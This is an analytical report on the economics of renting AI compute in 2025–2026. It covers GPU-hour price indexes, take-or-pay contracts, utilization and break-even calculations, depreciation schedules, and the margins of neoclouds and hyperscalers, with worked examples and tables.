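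The curve reflected the fall in prices during 2025. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, Silicon Data's chief executive, recalled that many people then believed prices would "keep going down forever". That belief helps to explain why a provider would accept a low five-year price in late 2025. On-demand prices at neoclouds then rose 15% to 20% in the first months of 2026.

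This test shows that a one-year forecast can be wrong by almost a factor of two, so a sensible valuation should also test a price about half as high as the curve implies. It doesn't show that the curve is usually too low, because it covers only one chip over one unusual year. Silicon Data may also have calculated the November 2025 curve later, since it launched the product only in April 2026.

### Renewals and refusals

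When a compute contract ends, the provider can rent the same chips to the same customer or to a new one. Cape Fear Advisors argues that the new price will fall between two limits. The lower limit is the cost of keeping the chips running, because any price above it is better than leaving them idle. The upper limit is what it would cost the customer to produce the same computing itself, adjusted for the time that would take and the risk of owning the equipment.

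At the example site, switching off every chip would save at most about $60 million in electricity, so the lower limit on price is about 14 cents per GPU-hour. A customer with the same costs as the provider could produce the computing for about $2.05 per GPU-hour before interest, but only after building a site. A shortage raises the upper limit because a customer will pay extra to avoid waiting.

Reports about Oracle's contract renewals look contradictory. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026) reported that Oracle said in September it was renewing contracts for four-year-old GPUs at 20% above the original price. In the same story, people familiar with the matter said Microsoft had declined to renew a 2023 contract with Oracle and was switching off the rented capacity, as part of a wider review of its cloud partnerships. The chips were an older generation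 that no longer met Microsoft's specifications.

Both can be true because Microsoft can build its own data centers and buy newer chips, while many smaller customers can't. Oracle reported its figure without giving the number of chips or naming the customers, so readers can't tell how much of its older equipment earned the premium. Whether Oracle lost revenue from Microsoft's decision depends on how quickly it found another customer and at what price.

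### Signs of oversupply in November 2026

Two of the most widely repeated signs of oversupply came from a single SemiAnalysis report to clients on November 24. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* and Parekh report its figures, so their articles count as one piece of evidence.

SemiAnalysis found that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12. SpaceX already charged large customers roughly that much, so the cut removed the premium that small customers had paid. Anthropic decided not to renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, which offered them to new customers for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below the market price. At $5, the H200s would bring in $2.2 billion a year if customers paid for every hour, and SpaceX would lose about $180 million in revenue for each month without a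 customer. Anthropic may be replacing old chips with new ones, so its decision doesn't necessarily mean that it needs less computing.

SemiAnalysis also found that contract prices for NVIDIA's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November. It attributes the fall to new supply rather than weaker demand, according to 华尔街见闻. NVIDIA and its partners are adding more than 600 MW, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX is building up to 3 GW before it has customers. About 300 MW that overseas customers used to rent also needs new tenants because of new US export rules. Buyers can now reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and negotiate on price.

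Ornn's figures are stronger evidence of falling prices because they come from actual deals. By late November, the B300's price had fallen 24% from its mid-October level. The H200 had fallen 16% since early November, and the B200 about 9%. The B200 still cost far more than in August, so a provider renewing an older contract could get a higher price than before even while market prices were falling.

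Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that rents for large clusters with fast connections were still rising sharply, and that the falls mostly affected clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs. Musk has an interest in that claim because SpaceX rents out large clusters. But SpaceX was also looking to rent GB300s that were already running, which suggests that chips are scarce now even as more become available for 2027.

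The Information reported unused capacity in *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* and, on December 3, in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. The second story relied on GPU brokers, according to Faisal (2026) in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*. One broker described a well-known startup that was renting out spare chips although it earned tens of millions of dollars a month. Under a take-or-pay contract, this resale doesn't change the cloud provider's contracted revenue. But the resold hours compete with the provider's on-demand sales, and the startup may reserve less next time.

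These reports are better evidence that short-term prices will fall in 2027 than that AI demand has fallen. Parekh quotes a June JPMorgan estimate that shipments of new AI chips will rise 43%, from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Demand could grow by a third that year and still fall short of the extra supply. Providers with short contracts, old chips or new sites without customers are the most exposed.

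### Choosing a price for a contract

An analyst can value a provider's contracts in five steps:

1. Read the exit terms and find the period for which the customer must pay. Leave optional extensions out.
2. For that period, multiply the contract price by the committed volume, starting from the date the chips will be ready. Changes in market prices don't matter unless the contract adjusts for them.
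3. Put prices on the same basis before comparing them with other deals. Convert grid power to server power, and note any shares or guarantees exchanged alongside the contract.
4. For later years, estimate the price of the same chip at the age it will have reached, for the likely length of the next contract. Test several prices, including one near the cost of keeping it running.
5. For capacity sold on demand, use an index that measures the same service and multiply by expected paid hours, not by every hour in the year.

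Suppose the example site's chips are B200s and one customer has a five-year take-or-pay contract at about $2.74 per GPU-hour, for a backlog of $6.0 billion. Applying Silicon Data's $7.21 to the same hours would give $15.8 billion, overstating the backlog by $9.8 billion. Costs would stay at $4.5 billion, so forecast gross profit would rise from $1.5 billion to $11.3 billion. The choice of index would add another error, since the highest and lowest December prices give totals that differ by $5.0 billion.

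In October, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the revenue from a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at $40 billion a year, an industry-wide figure that could lead to the same mistake. It matches CoreWeave's price for contracts of a few months, but the five-year contracts that Cape Fear Advisors examined pay less than half as much per megawatt.

Market prices start to affect the provider's revenue when the contract ends. If the example provider renewed at 20% above its old price of $2.74, the increase Oracle reported for some of its chips, revenue in the sixth year would be $1,440 million and gross profit $540 million. If it had to accept half the old price, revenue would be $600 million. That would cover the $300 million of rent, power and other running costs, but after $600 million of depreciation the provider would have a gross loss of $300 million.

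## How to calculate a cloud provider's margin

A contract's price gives the provider's revenue. To find the margin, an analyst also needs the cost of supplying the hours that customers pay for:

cost per paid GPU-hour = (depreciation + rent + other fixed costs + power) ÷ paid hours

At the example site, $600 million of depreciation, $180 million of rent, $60 million of power and $60 million of other running costs add up to $900 million. Dividing that total by 438 million paid GPU-hours gives a cost of $2.05 per GPU-hour, of which depreciation is $1.37, rent 41 cents and power 14 cents. Customers pay $2.74 per GPU-hour, so the provider earns a gross profit of about 68 cents.

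Power is the only one of these costs that falls much when chips stand idle. The other $840 million stays the same whether customers pay for every hour or half of them, so the cost per paid hour rises sharply as the provider sells fewer hours. The formula leaves out interest, which would add 58 cents per hour in the first year if the provider borrowed the full price of the equipment at 7%.

### Leased share, paid hours and busy hours

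Industry reports use the word "utilization" for several different measures, and each one affects a different company's revenue.

| Measure | What it counts | Whose revenue it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Leased share | Kilowatts under lease, as a share of kilowatts available | Landlord |
| Paid hours | Hours that customers owe money for | Cloud provider |
| Busy hours | Hours in which the chips are working | AI developer, and cloud providers that charge by use |

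Suppose an AI developer reserves the whole example site under a take-or-pay contract but keeps the chips busy only 60% of the time. The provider still earns $1,200 million and saves up to $24 million on electricity, so its gross profit could rise to $324 million. The developer bears the cost of the idle time, effectively paying $4.57 for each hour it uses. Anthropic has taken on this risk at a much larger scale, with minimum payments to Microsoft that average about $570 million a month from November 2026 to May 2033, based on figures from Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*.

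Busy hours matter more to a provider that charges by the token or request. Such a provider pays for the chips itself, so it has more to sell when it fits more customers' work onto each chip. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that Azure had grown faster than expected in the previous quarter, partly because efficiency gains across its chips freed capacity that it sold quickly. A neocloud that rents out whole servers doesn't gain this way, because its customer keeps the extra output.

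Published utilization figures are hard to compare because they count different things. CBRE's 98.6% is the share of data-center space leased in eight North American markets. In 2019, Microsoft researchers reported that GPUs assigned to jobs on one internal cluster were busy about 52% of the time, though that cluster ran older and smaller models than today's. Meta reported in 2024 that more than 90% of a 54-day Llama 3 training period went to useful work, despite hundreds of interruptions. That figure accounts for time lost to failures during one very large job, but not for the hours when chips sit idle between jobs.

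Chips with a high busy share can still have unused capacity. NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool counts a chip as busy whenever any program is running on it, even if the program uses little of the chip. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, raising the number of simultaneous requests nearly quadrupled the output of the same chips, yet the tool could have reported them as close to 100% busy at both loads.

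Outside analysts most need to know the share of hours that customers pay for. Cloud companies seldom publish it, but their executives give indirect evidence. According to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as fast. This suggests that few hours go unsold, but it doesn't show how many of the sold hours customers use.

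### Break-even at the example site

If the provider sells the example site by the hour instead of under one contract, its break-even point is the share of hours at which revenue just covers costs:

break-even share = fixed costs ÷ (revenue at full sales − power at full sales)

That is 840 ÷ (1,200 − 60), or 73.7%. The table assumes that the price stays at $2.74 and that power use falls in proportion to paid hours.

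| Share of hours paid | Cost per paid hour | Gross profit, $ million | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.05 | 300 | 25% |
| 90% | $2.27 | 186 | 17.2% |
| 80% | $2.53 | 72 | 7.5% |
| 73.7% | $2.74 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | $3.33 | −156 | −21.7% |

Idle chips still draw some power, and many leases charge for a minimum amount of it. Neither changes the result much, because power is a small part of the total. If the power bill didn't fall at all, the break-even share would be 75%.

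The share of hours a provider must sell to break even depends heavily on which costs are counted. A provider that has already bought its chips can cover rent, power and other running costs if customers pay for 21% of its hours, so it has good reason to stay open long after it stops making a gross profit. A provider that also has to cover the first year's interest at 7% needs about 96%. At 80% utilization, two analysts could therefore call the same site safe or close to failure, depending on whether they count interest.

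A 10% price cut raises the break-even share of paid hours from 73.7% to 82.4%. If the site's chips were B200s rented at Silicon Data's December on-demand price of $7.21, the provider would break even with 27% of hours paid. A provider selling on demand in late 2026 could therefore leave many chips idle and still make money, but if prices fell back to the forward curve's $3.91, the break-even share would rise to about 51%.

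### How long the chips last

Depreciation is the largest cost in the formula, and it depends on how long the provider estimates the chips will stay useful. The provider's auditors check whether that estimate is reasonable.

| Assumed chip life | Depreciation, $ million a year | Gross profit, $ million | Cost per paid hour | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 600 | 300 | $2.05 | 73.7% |
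| 5 years | 720 | 180 | $2.33 | 84.2% |
| 4 years | 900 | 0 | $2.74 | 100% |

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused hyperscalers of inflating their profits by depreciating equipment over too many years. He argued that AI chips have a product cycle of two to three years and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. With a three-year equipment life, the example site would have a gross loss of $300 million a year.

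NVIDIA replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that A100s, released in 2020, were still in heavy use. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that when a contract for some H100s ended, the company rented them out again almost immediately for about 95% of the original price. Both companies benefit when people expect GPUs to last, because buyers will pay more for them and lenders will lend more against them.

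Burry is right that NVIDIA now releases new chips much more often than every six years, but a new chip doesn't make the old one worthless. The old chip's value depends on how much it can earn in its later years. Suppose the example site's chips rent for $2.74 for four years and then for half that price for two more.

| Gross profit, $ million | Years 1 to 4, each | Years 5 and 6, each | Total over six years |
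|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year schedule | 300 | −300 | 600 |
| Four-year schedule | 0 | 300 | 600 |

The total is the same because the schedule affects only when the provider records the cost. In practice, the six-year provider would probably have to write down its chips when the price fell, which would bring the losses forward. An investor who valued the company on its profit in the first four years would overpay under the six-year schedule.

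A long contract limits the risk. If the example provider has a five-year take-or-pay contract at $2.74 and the chips are worthless afterward, it still makes $900 million of gross profit over the five years, or $180 million a year. With a six-year depreciation schedule, it would report $1,500 million over the contract and then lose $600 million when it wrote off the chips. An analyst can check whether a provider's contracts run at least as long as its depreciation schedule, and treat results for any years that no contract covers as dependent on a forecast of the price of old chips.

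Companies assume different useful lives for their servers. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, went from four years to six in 2022 and 2023. Meta moved to five and a half years in January 2025. In the same month, Amazon cut the life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of development in AI. Among neoclouds, CoreWeave has used six years and Nebius four. The example site would have a gross margin of 25% on CoreWeave's schedule and zero on Nebius's.

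CoreWeave's profit is especially sensitive to the choice of depreciation schedule. Its depreciation and amortization came to $1,393 million in the second quarter of 2026. If only half of that came from equipment on a six-year schedule, switching to a five-year schedule would add about $140 million to quarterly depreciation, more than the $128 million of adjusted operating income that CoreWeave reported.

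In the most recent change, Microsoft spreads the cost of its data centers and offices over 25 years instead of 15, starting in July 2026. For a building that cost $1.2 billion, annual depreciation would fall from $80 million to $48 million. Microsoft expects little benefit to its operating income in the first year. The larger effect is on leases. A lease can count as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of the building's remaining life, which is 11.25 years for a new building with a 15-year life and 18.75 years for one with a 25-year life. A new 15-year lease that would have been a finance lease under the old assumption can therefore be an operating lease under the new one.

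Microsoft counts finance leases as capital spending but not operating leases, so using more operating leases in place of finance leases lowers its reported spending even though it occupies the same buildings. It lowered its capital spending forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion for this reason. Its cloud gross margin may also fall slightly on new leases, because the whole rent of an operating lease counts as a direct cost.

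### What rents on old chips show

The strongest evidence for long GPU lives comes from the rental market of 2026. Fortune reported Intrator's comment in August that CoreWeave's older chips were renting at prices last seen years before. Oracle's 20% premium on renewed contracts for four-year-old GPUs is further evidence, since a chip that rents for more in its fifth year than in its first clearly hasn't lost its value.

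These prices come from a shortage, though, which raises the rent on every working chip. The renewals also cover only chips that found a customer, so the average leaves out any that broke down or that the owner switched off. Microsoft's decision not to renew with Oracle shows that at least one large customer found old chips unsuitable while others were paying more for them.

An old chip can also be worth replacing while it still earns money, because it uses power that a new chip could use. Once the example site's chips are fully depreciated, they cost $300 million a year to run. New chips in the same building would earn $300 million of gross profit on the original contract terms, less about $252 million of first-year interest. The old chips are therefore worth keeping if they rent for more than about 79 cents per hour, 29% of the original price. If new chips could instead bring in $2 billion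 a year, close to IREN's recent price for three-year contracts, the old ones would have to rent for more than $2.62 per hour. High rental prices for new chips can therefore shorten the life of old ones where power is limited.

### CoreWeave's margins

CoreWeave reports several margins, and the differences between them are as informative as the margins themselves. The table compares its results for the third quarter of 2025, published on Business Wire, with those for the second quarter of 2026.

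| CoreWeave | July to September 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ million | 1,365 | 2,575 |
| Adjusted EBITDA margin | 61% | 59% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 16% | 5% |
| Operating margin | 4% | −2% |
| Net margin | −8% | −24% |

The adjusted EBITDA margin hardly changed because it excludes depreciation, the cost that changed most. Depreciation is nearly all of the difference between adjusted EBITDA and adjusted operating income, and it rose from about 45 cents to 54 cents per dollar of revenue. That rise accounts for most of the 11-point fall in the adjusted operating margin. It also fits the earlier explanation that new sites lowered the margin, since a site's depreciation starts before customers have paid for many hours. The example site's depreciation is 50 cents per dollar of revenue when all its hours are paid for.

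The reported operating margin fell less than the adjusted margin, by about six points, because the share-based pay and other costs that the adjusted margin excludes stayed at roughly $170 million a quarter while revenue nearly doubled.

Net margin fell by 16 points. Interest expense rose from $311 million to $640 million, or from 23% to 25% of revenue, which accounts for only two of those points. About half of the fall came from tax and other items, which reduced the loss by roughly $150 million in 2025 but only about $60 million in 2026. Weaker pricing and rising debt therefore don't explain the whole drop.

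*CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that CoreWeave had revenue of $3.66 billion and a net loss of $709 million in the third quarter of 2026, a net margin of −19%. CoreWeave raised its full-year forecast to adjusted operating income of $1.275 billion to $1.375 billion on revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion. That is a margin of about 10%, up from the roughly 8% implied by its August forecast. But interest from the second quarter alone equals about half of the adjusted operating income that CoreWeave expects for the whole year.

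### Oracle's reported and promised margins

Oracle is the clearest example of how far the margin on AI computing in a single quarter can differ from the margin in a project's plan. *Oracle's cloud business reportedly posts just 14% gross margin despite AI demand* cites press reports, based on the company's internal documents, that Oracle had about $900 million in revenue from renting out servers with NVIDIA chips in the three months to August 2025 and made about $125 million of gross profit, or 14%. Oracle declined to comment.

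Oracle presented a much higher margin at a meeting with analysts that October. An AI project that brought in $60 billion over six years would have a gross margin of 35%, or $3.5 billion of gross profit a year on $10 billion of revenue, according to Fortune's *Oracle declines on concerns about fulfilling AI cloud demand* (2025). Oracle later gave a range of 30% to 40% for all its AI data centers and said that delivering capacity faster would get it to that range quickly, Computer Weekly reported.

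Both the 14% and the 35% could be accurate. A site with the example's costs would need a price of about $3.16 per GPU-hour to earn 35% if customers paid for every hour. If they paid for only 74% of the hours, perhaps because part of the site had just opened, the margin would fall to 14%. But low prices or expensive chips could also produce a 14% margin, and those problems wouldn't go away as sites filled. The best test of Oracle's explanation would be the margin on sites open for a year or more.

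Oracle expects its gross margin to fall further. Management said in June 2026 that it would "step down" in the fiscal year ending May 2027, according to Trefis' *Oracle Just Showed Wall Street the AI Boom* (2026). The company planned a net cash outlay of around $70 billion on new capacity that year and expected to raise about $40 billion in debt and equity. Some of the fall in margin would happen even if every AI project met its target. For example, if a software company with $40 billion of sales at a 75% margin adds $20 billion of AI computing sales at 35%, its overall margin drops to about 62%, although its gross profit rises by 23%.

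Oracle's *From the Q4 earnings call* (2026) argues that the company's computing infrastructure business can keep increasing its "aggregate margin dollars", as its database business has. Those dollars are gross profit, so they also have to cover the interest on the new debt before shareholders gain anything.

### Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Microsoft reports a gross margin for Microsoft Cloud, which combines Azure with online software such as Microsoft 365. That margin fell from 71% in the third quarter of 2024 to 68% a year later, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*, and to 65% in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft attributed the latest fall to Azure's growing share of sales, investment in AI infrastructure and heavier use of its products, and said efficiency gains partly offset these effects.

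Over those seven quarters, cloud revenue rose from $38.9 billion to $59.3 billion, and gross profit rose from about $27.6 billion to $38.5 billion. The extra revenue earned a gross margin of a little over 50%, well below the older business's margin. It is still about twice the example site's 25% because much of the added revenue comes from software and ordinary computing. Microsoft expected the margin to be about the same in the following quarter, when cloud revenue grew 30% to $63.9 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*.

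The operating margin has held up better than the gross margin. Revenue in Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud division rose 32% in the second quarter of 2026, while gross profit rose 24% and operating expenses rose 10%. The division's operating margin was about 41%, almost unchanged from a year earlier.

Microsoft reported that heavier use of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, raised the cost of running it and lowered the division's gross margin. Microsoft began charging for Copilot by use in June 2026, and margins improved during the quarter. Under a fixed subscription the provider pays for extra use, while a usage charge passes much of that cost to the customer. Companies that sell AI software therefore face a risk from heavy use that a neocloud with take-or-pay contracts doesn't.

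Amazon reports an operating margin for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), but no gross margin. Amazon (2026) reported third-quarter AWS sales of $46.0 billion and operating income of $17.8 billion, a margin of 38.7%. A year earlier, operating income was $11.4 billion on about $33 billion of sales, or roughly 34.5%. The margin rose while AWS was adding AI chips quickly, so rapid building doesn't always lower a margin. AWS also sells storage, databases and ordinary computing, and Amazon doesn't report their margins separately, so 38.7% is a poor estimate of the AWS margin on AI chips alone.

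Google Cloud's margin is less steady because the business has been changing. Its operating margin was about 24% in the third quarter of 2025 and 30% in the fourth. Revenue has since doubled, reaching $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Sales of systems built around Google's own AI chip, the TPU, were "a meaningful contributor" to that growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Equipment sales can bring in a large sum in one quarter and may earn a different margin from renting out the same chips. Google also expected absorbing Wiz, a security company it bought, to lower the cloud margin by a low single-digit number of percentage points for the rest of 2026 (S&P Global, 2026). At the latest revenue, each point is worth about $300 million a quarter.

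The published figures for these companies measure different things, so a comparison needs the definition beside each number.

| Business | Period | Type of margin | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | April to June 2026 | Adjusted operating | 5% |
| Oracle, NVIDIA server rental | June to August 2025 | Gross, from press reports | 14% |
| Microsoft Cloud | April to June 2026 | Gross | 65% |
| Microsoft Intelligent Cloud | April to June 2026 | Operating | about 41% |
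| AWS | July to September 2026 | Operating | 38.7% |

CoreWeave's and AWS's margins are the most comparable because both are calculated after depreciation and staff costs, though CoreWeave's excludes share-based pay. The gap of more than 30 percentage points comes partly from the products each company sells and partly from CoreWeave's many new sites, so it doesn't measure how much better AWS is at renting out GPUs.

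### Why hyperscalers can accept lower prices

Suppose a hyperscaler builds a site that supplies the same amount of computing as the example site, using chips it designed itself. It doesn't pay a chip maker's profit, and its equipment costs 30% less, or $2.52 billion. It also borrows at 5% instead of 7%, and all other costs are the same. The 30% and the 5% are invented.

| Cost per paid hour | Neocloud | Hyperscaler with its own chips |
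|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $1.37 | $0.96 |
| Rent, power and other running costs | $0.68 | $0.68 |
| First-year interest | $0.58 | $0.29 |
| Total | $2.63 | $1.93 |

If the market price fell 20%, to $2.19, the neocloud would lose about $190 million a year after interest, while the hyperscaler would still earn about $115 million. The hyperscaler's cheaper chips account for about 58 cents of the 70-cent difference between their costs, including the interest saved by borrowing less, and its lower interest rate accounts for the other 12 cents.

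Actual interest rates can be much further apart. Wheatley reported that some CoreWeave bonds had recently yielded more than 16%, which reflects investors' fear of default more than the cost of CoreWeave's existing loans. Hyperscalers also need to borrow less, since they can pay for much of their equipment with profits from their other businesses. But those profits don't always cover their spending. Amazon's operations produced $168.3 billion of cash in the year to September 2026, yet its free cash flow was −$42.4 billion. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter alone, after record capital spending of $51.4 billion. Hyperscalers therefore also depend on investors' patience for cheap capital, though less than neoclouds do.

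Software sales also help a hyperscaler offset lower GPU prices. If its chip customers also spent $100 million a year on its storage and databases, at a 60% gross margin, the extra $60 million in gross profit would cover a price cut of about 14 cents per GPU-hour. Jassy has said that AI use leads customers to buy more ordinary computing, storage and networking from AWS. A neocloud that rents out chips and sells little else has few such sales to make up for a lower price.

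Amazon says that customers who used its in-house chips saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 4% of AWS sales. The figure covers both the Trainium AI chip and Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and it depends on Amazon's estimate of what those customers would have paid otherwise. It suggests that Amazon passes some of the savings from its chips on to customers. Customers' spending commitments for the two chips rose more than 20-fold in a year, though Amazon didn't give the starting amount.

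A hyperscaler's savings from designing its own chips don't apply to all of its computing. Many customers want NVIDIA chips because they wrote their software for them, and the hyperscaler doesn't save on those. When Microsoft rents capacity from IREN, its cost is IREN's price of about $2.21 per GPU-hour, whatever its own chips cost. Neoclouds may also be able to buy cheaper chips, since Google already sells TPU systems and Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027, but the price would include Google's or Amazon's profit.

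A hyperscaler that can afford a lower price may still refuse it, because it can use the same capacity for other customers or its own products. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October that the company would take very large computing customers "as long as the pricing is right" and would otherwise wait to build a broader business (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than the leading AI developers, so Microsoft can turn down a large developer's offer more easily than a neocloud with a few big customers.

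## How to trace a price cut from AI developers to landlords

When AI developers cut prices to compete, they have a reason to ask cloud providers for cheaper computing, which gives cloud providers a reason to ask landlords for lower rent. Either supplier can refuse. Pass-through, the share of a price change that one company transfers to the next, can be zero for years under a fixed contract and large once the contract ends. To estimate it, an analyst needs to know which prices the companies can renegotiate and how easily each company could replace the other.

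### Derived demand and scarce inputs

Demand for data centers is what economists call derived demand, because buyers want the buildings only to help produce something else. Cloud providers lease buildings because developers rent chips, and developers rent chips because people use their models. A lower price for AI models therefore doesn't by itself reduce demand for buildings. In the earlier token-price example, a 20% price cut at the lower elasticity reduced the developer's revenue by 11% but increased the GPU-hours it needed by 12%.

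Demand for computing can still fall, for example if developers reduce the GPU-hours needed per token faster than use grows. How far prices then fall depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. Supply elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity that sellers offer when the price changes by 1%. For small changes:

change in quantity offered = supply elasticity × price change

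change in quantity wanted = demand shift − demand elasticity × price change

The price settles where these quantities match, which gives:

price change = demand shift ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose demand falls 20% and the demand elasticity is 1.

| Supply elasticity | Price change | Quantity change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −18% | −2% |
| 2 | −6.7% | −13% |

An elasticity of 0.1 is a plausible guess for finished data centers over a year or two, because the buildings already exist. The example landlord would save at most its $20 million of operating costs by closing, so it does better to stay open at any rent above 11% of the current level. An elasticity of 2 suits a period of several years, because landlords then have time to start more buildings or stop starting them. The formula applies only to prices that companies are free to change, and it is less accurate for large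 shifts.

Demand for data-center space probably responds weakly to rent, because rent is a small part of the price of computing. At the example site, rent is 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. If the landlord cut rent by 10% and the provider passed on the whole saving, the price of a GPU-hour would fall 1.5%. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers would buy about 2.3% more hours, so the demand elasticity for space would be only about 0.23. A 20% fall in demand would then lower rents by about 9% if the supply elasticity were 2. If the supply elasticity were 0.1, rents would fall by about 60% under the simple formula, or about 50% under an exact calculation with constant elasticities. Actual tenants can also lease space they would otherwise have built, which would make the fall smaller. Even so, rents on uncommitted space can change a lot while supply is fixed.

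### Three questions at each contract

For each contract, an analyst can ask whether the price is open to change, whether the buyer has alternatives, and whether the seller has spare capacity. The contract's end date determines when the price can change, and the alternatives on each side determine how much it changes. The table gives rough answers for late 2026.

| Contract | When the price opens | Buyer's alternatives | Seller's spare capacity |
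|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and cloud provider | At once for on-demand use; at the end of a take-or-pay term | Several clouds, though large blocks are scarce | Little now, more from early 2027 |
| Cloud provider and landlord | At the end of the lease | Very few finished buildings | Almost none |
| Cloud provider and chip maker | At the next order | Chips from AMD, Google and Amazon | Growing in 2027 |
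| Landlord or cloud provider and power company | When the tariff or supply contract changes | On-site generation | Little where grid queues are long |

Suppose the developer that rents the example site asks for a 10% discount with two years left on its take-or-pay contract. The provider has no reason to give up $120 million a year without getting something in return, but it might accept in exchange for two more years at the lower price. It would lose $240 million over the first two years and receive $2,160 million over the next two. Ignoring interest, the provider should agree only if it expects the same chips to earn less than $960 million a year once the old contract ends. That is about $2.19 per GPU-hour, 20% below the current contract price. In late 2026, customers were renewing some old chips at higher prices, so many providers could refuse.

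Economic theory gives some support to the idea that suppliers cut their prices when their customers compete harder. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one developer that sells computing and model access to two competing companies, which build their own AI products on it. Stronger price competition between the two companies can raise their profits while lowering the developer's, and in some cases it raises profits for all three companies. This is partly because the developer adjusts its own prices in response. A supplier can do this for on-demand computing and at renewals, but not during a fixed contract.

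The next contract is between the cloud provider and the landlord. Moving is expensive for the provider even after the lease ends. Suppose the example provider could save 25% of its rent, or $45 million a year, by moving to another building. If the move shut down the chips for a month, the provider would lose $100 million of revenue, more than two years of savings, on top of the cost of the move. The provider has its best chance to bargain when it is about to replace its chips, because it can install the new ones in another building before it switches off the old ones. But vacancy is only 1.4% in the main North American markets, so it may not find space for them.

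Chip makers sell equipment outright, so a lower price for the next generation doesn't reduce the costs of a provider that has already paid for its chips. Power companies mostly charge regulator-approved tariffs that include a fee for capacity as well as a charge for each kilowatt-hour, so a provider can't expect a lower electricity price when its sales fall. Even if electricity prices fell 10%, the example provider would save only $6 million a year.

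### How little a lower rent can help

The example provider pays $180 million in rent, which is 20% of its $900 million in costs. If the price of its GPU-hours falls by 10%, it loses $120 million a year in revenue. The table shows the result if the landlord agrees to share that loss.

| Rent cut | Provider saves, $ million | Share of the $120 million | Landlord's NOI, $ million | Landlord's yield on cost |
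|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 15% | 142 | 10.1% |
| 25% | 45 | 37.5% | 115 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 90 | 75% | 70 | 5.0% |
| 67% | 120 | 100% | 40 | 2.9% |

Cutting the rent by a quarter lowers the landlord's NOI by 28% and covers little more than a third of the provider's loss. If the landlord had borrowed the full $1.4 billion for the building at 6.25%, it would owe $87.5 million of interest a year. Its NOI would still cover that interest after a rent cut of up to 40%, but a 40% cut would offset only a 6% fall in GPU prices. A landlord with a valid lease would consider such a cut only if the tenant might otherwise stop paying.

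Cheaper chips would help the provider far more than cheaper rent. If its next set of equipment cost 10% less, it would save $60 million a year in depreciation and about $25 million in first-year interest, while a 10% cut in rent would save $18 million. Rent is one of the provider's smaller costs, which weakens the case that falling GPU prices will force rents down in proportion.

### Who would absorb a squeeze

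Many investors expect neoclouds to lose the most from a price cut, arguing that these companies have fixed rent, heavy debt and few other products to sell. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" after its third-quarter results, although the company had just raised its forecast. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's interest bill was $846 million in the quarter, or 23% of revenue, and that customers' advance payments brought in more cash than its operations did.

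The example provider would be similarly fragile if it borrowed the full price of its equipment, since a 4% price cut would leave it with nothing after interest. But a cut in market prices affects only the hours it hasn't sold yet. CoreWeave had a backlog of $132.5 billion, about nine years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, though much of that backlog depends on sites that haven't opened. The case against neoclouds is strongest for those whose customer contracts end well before their leases and loans.

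Hyperscalers could also lose, because they buy computing as well as sell it. If Microsoft resold the 200 MW it rents from IREN at HSBC's estimate of $17 million to $18 million per megawatt and then cut its prices by 20%, Microsoft's revenue would fall by about $700 million a year, while IREN's would not change because its price is fixed.

The results so far give only weak support for this view. Microsoft's cloud gross margin has fallen as AI has become a larger share of its sales, but AWS's operating margin rose over the past year. Global Data Center Hub contrasts neoclouds, which borrow to build, with hyperscalers that pay out of operating cash. The difference is less clear for Amazon and Alphabet, which recently spent more than the cash from their operations. Both still have large profits from other businesses, so a hyperscaler is more likely to survive a squeeze than to avoid one.

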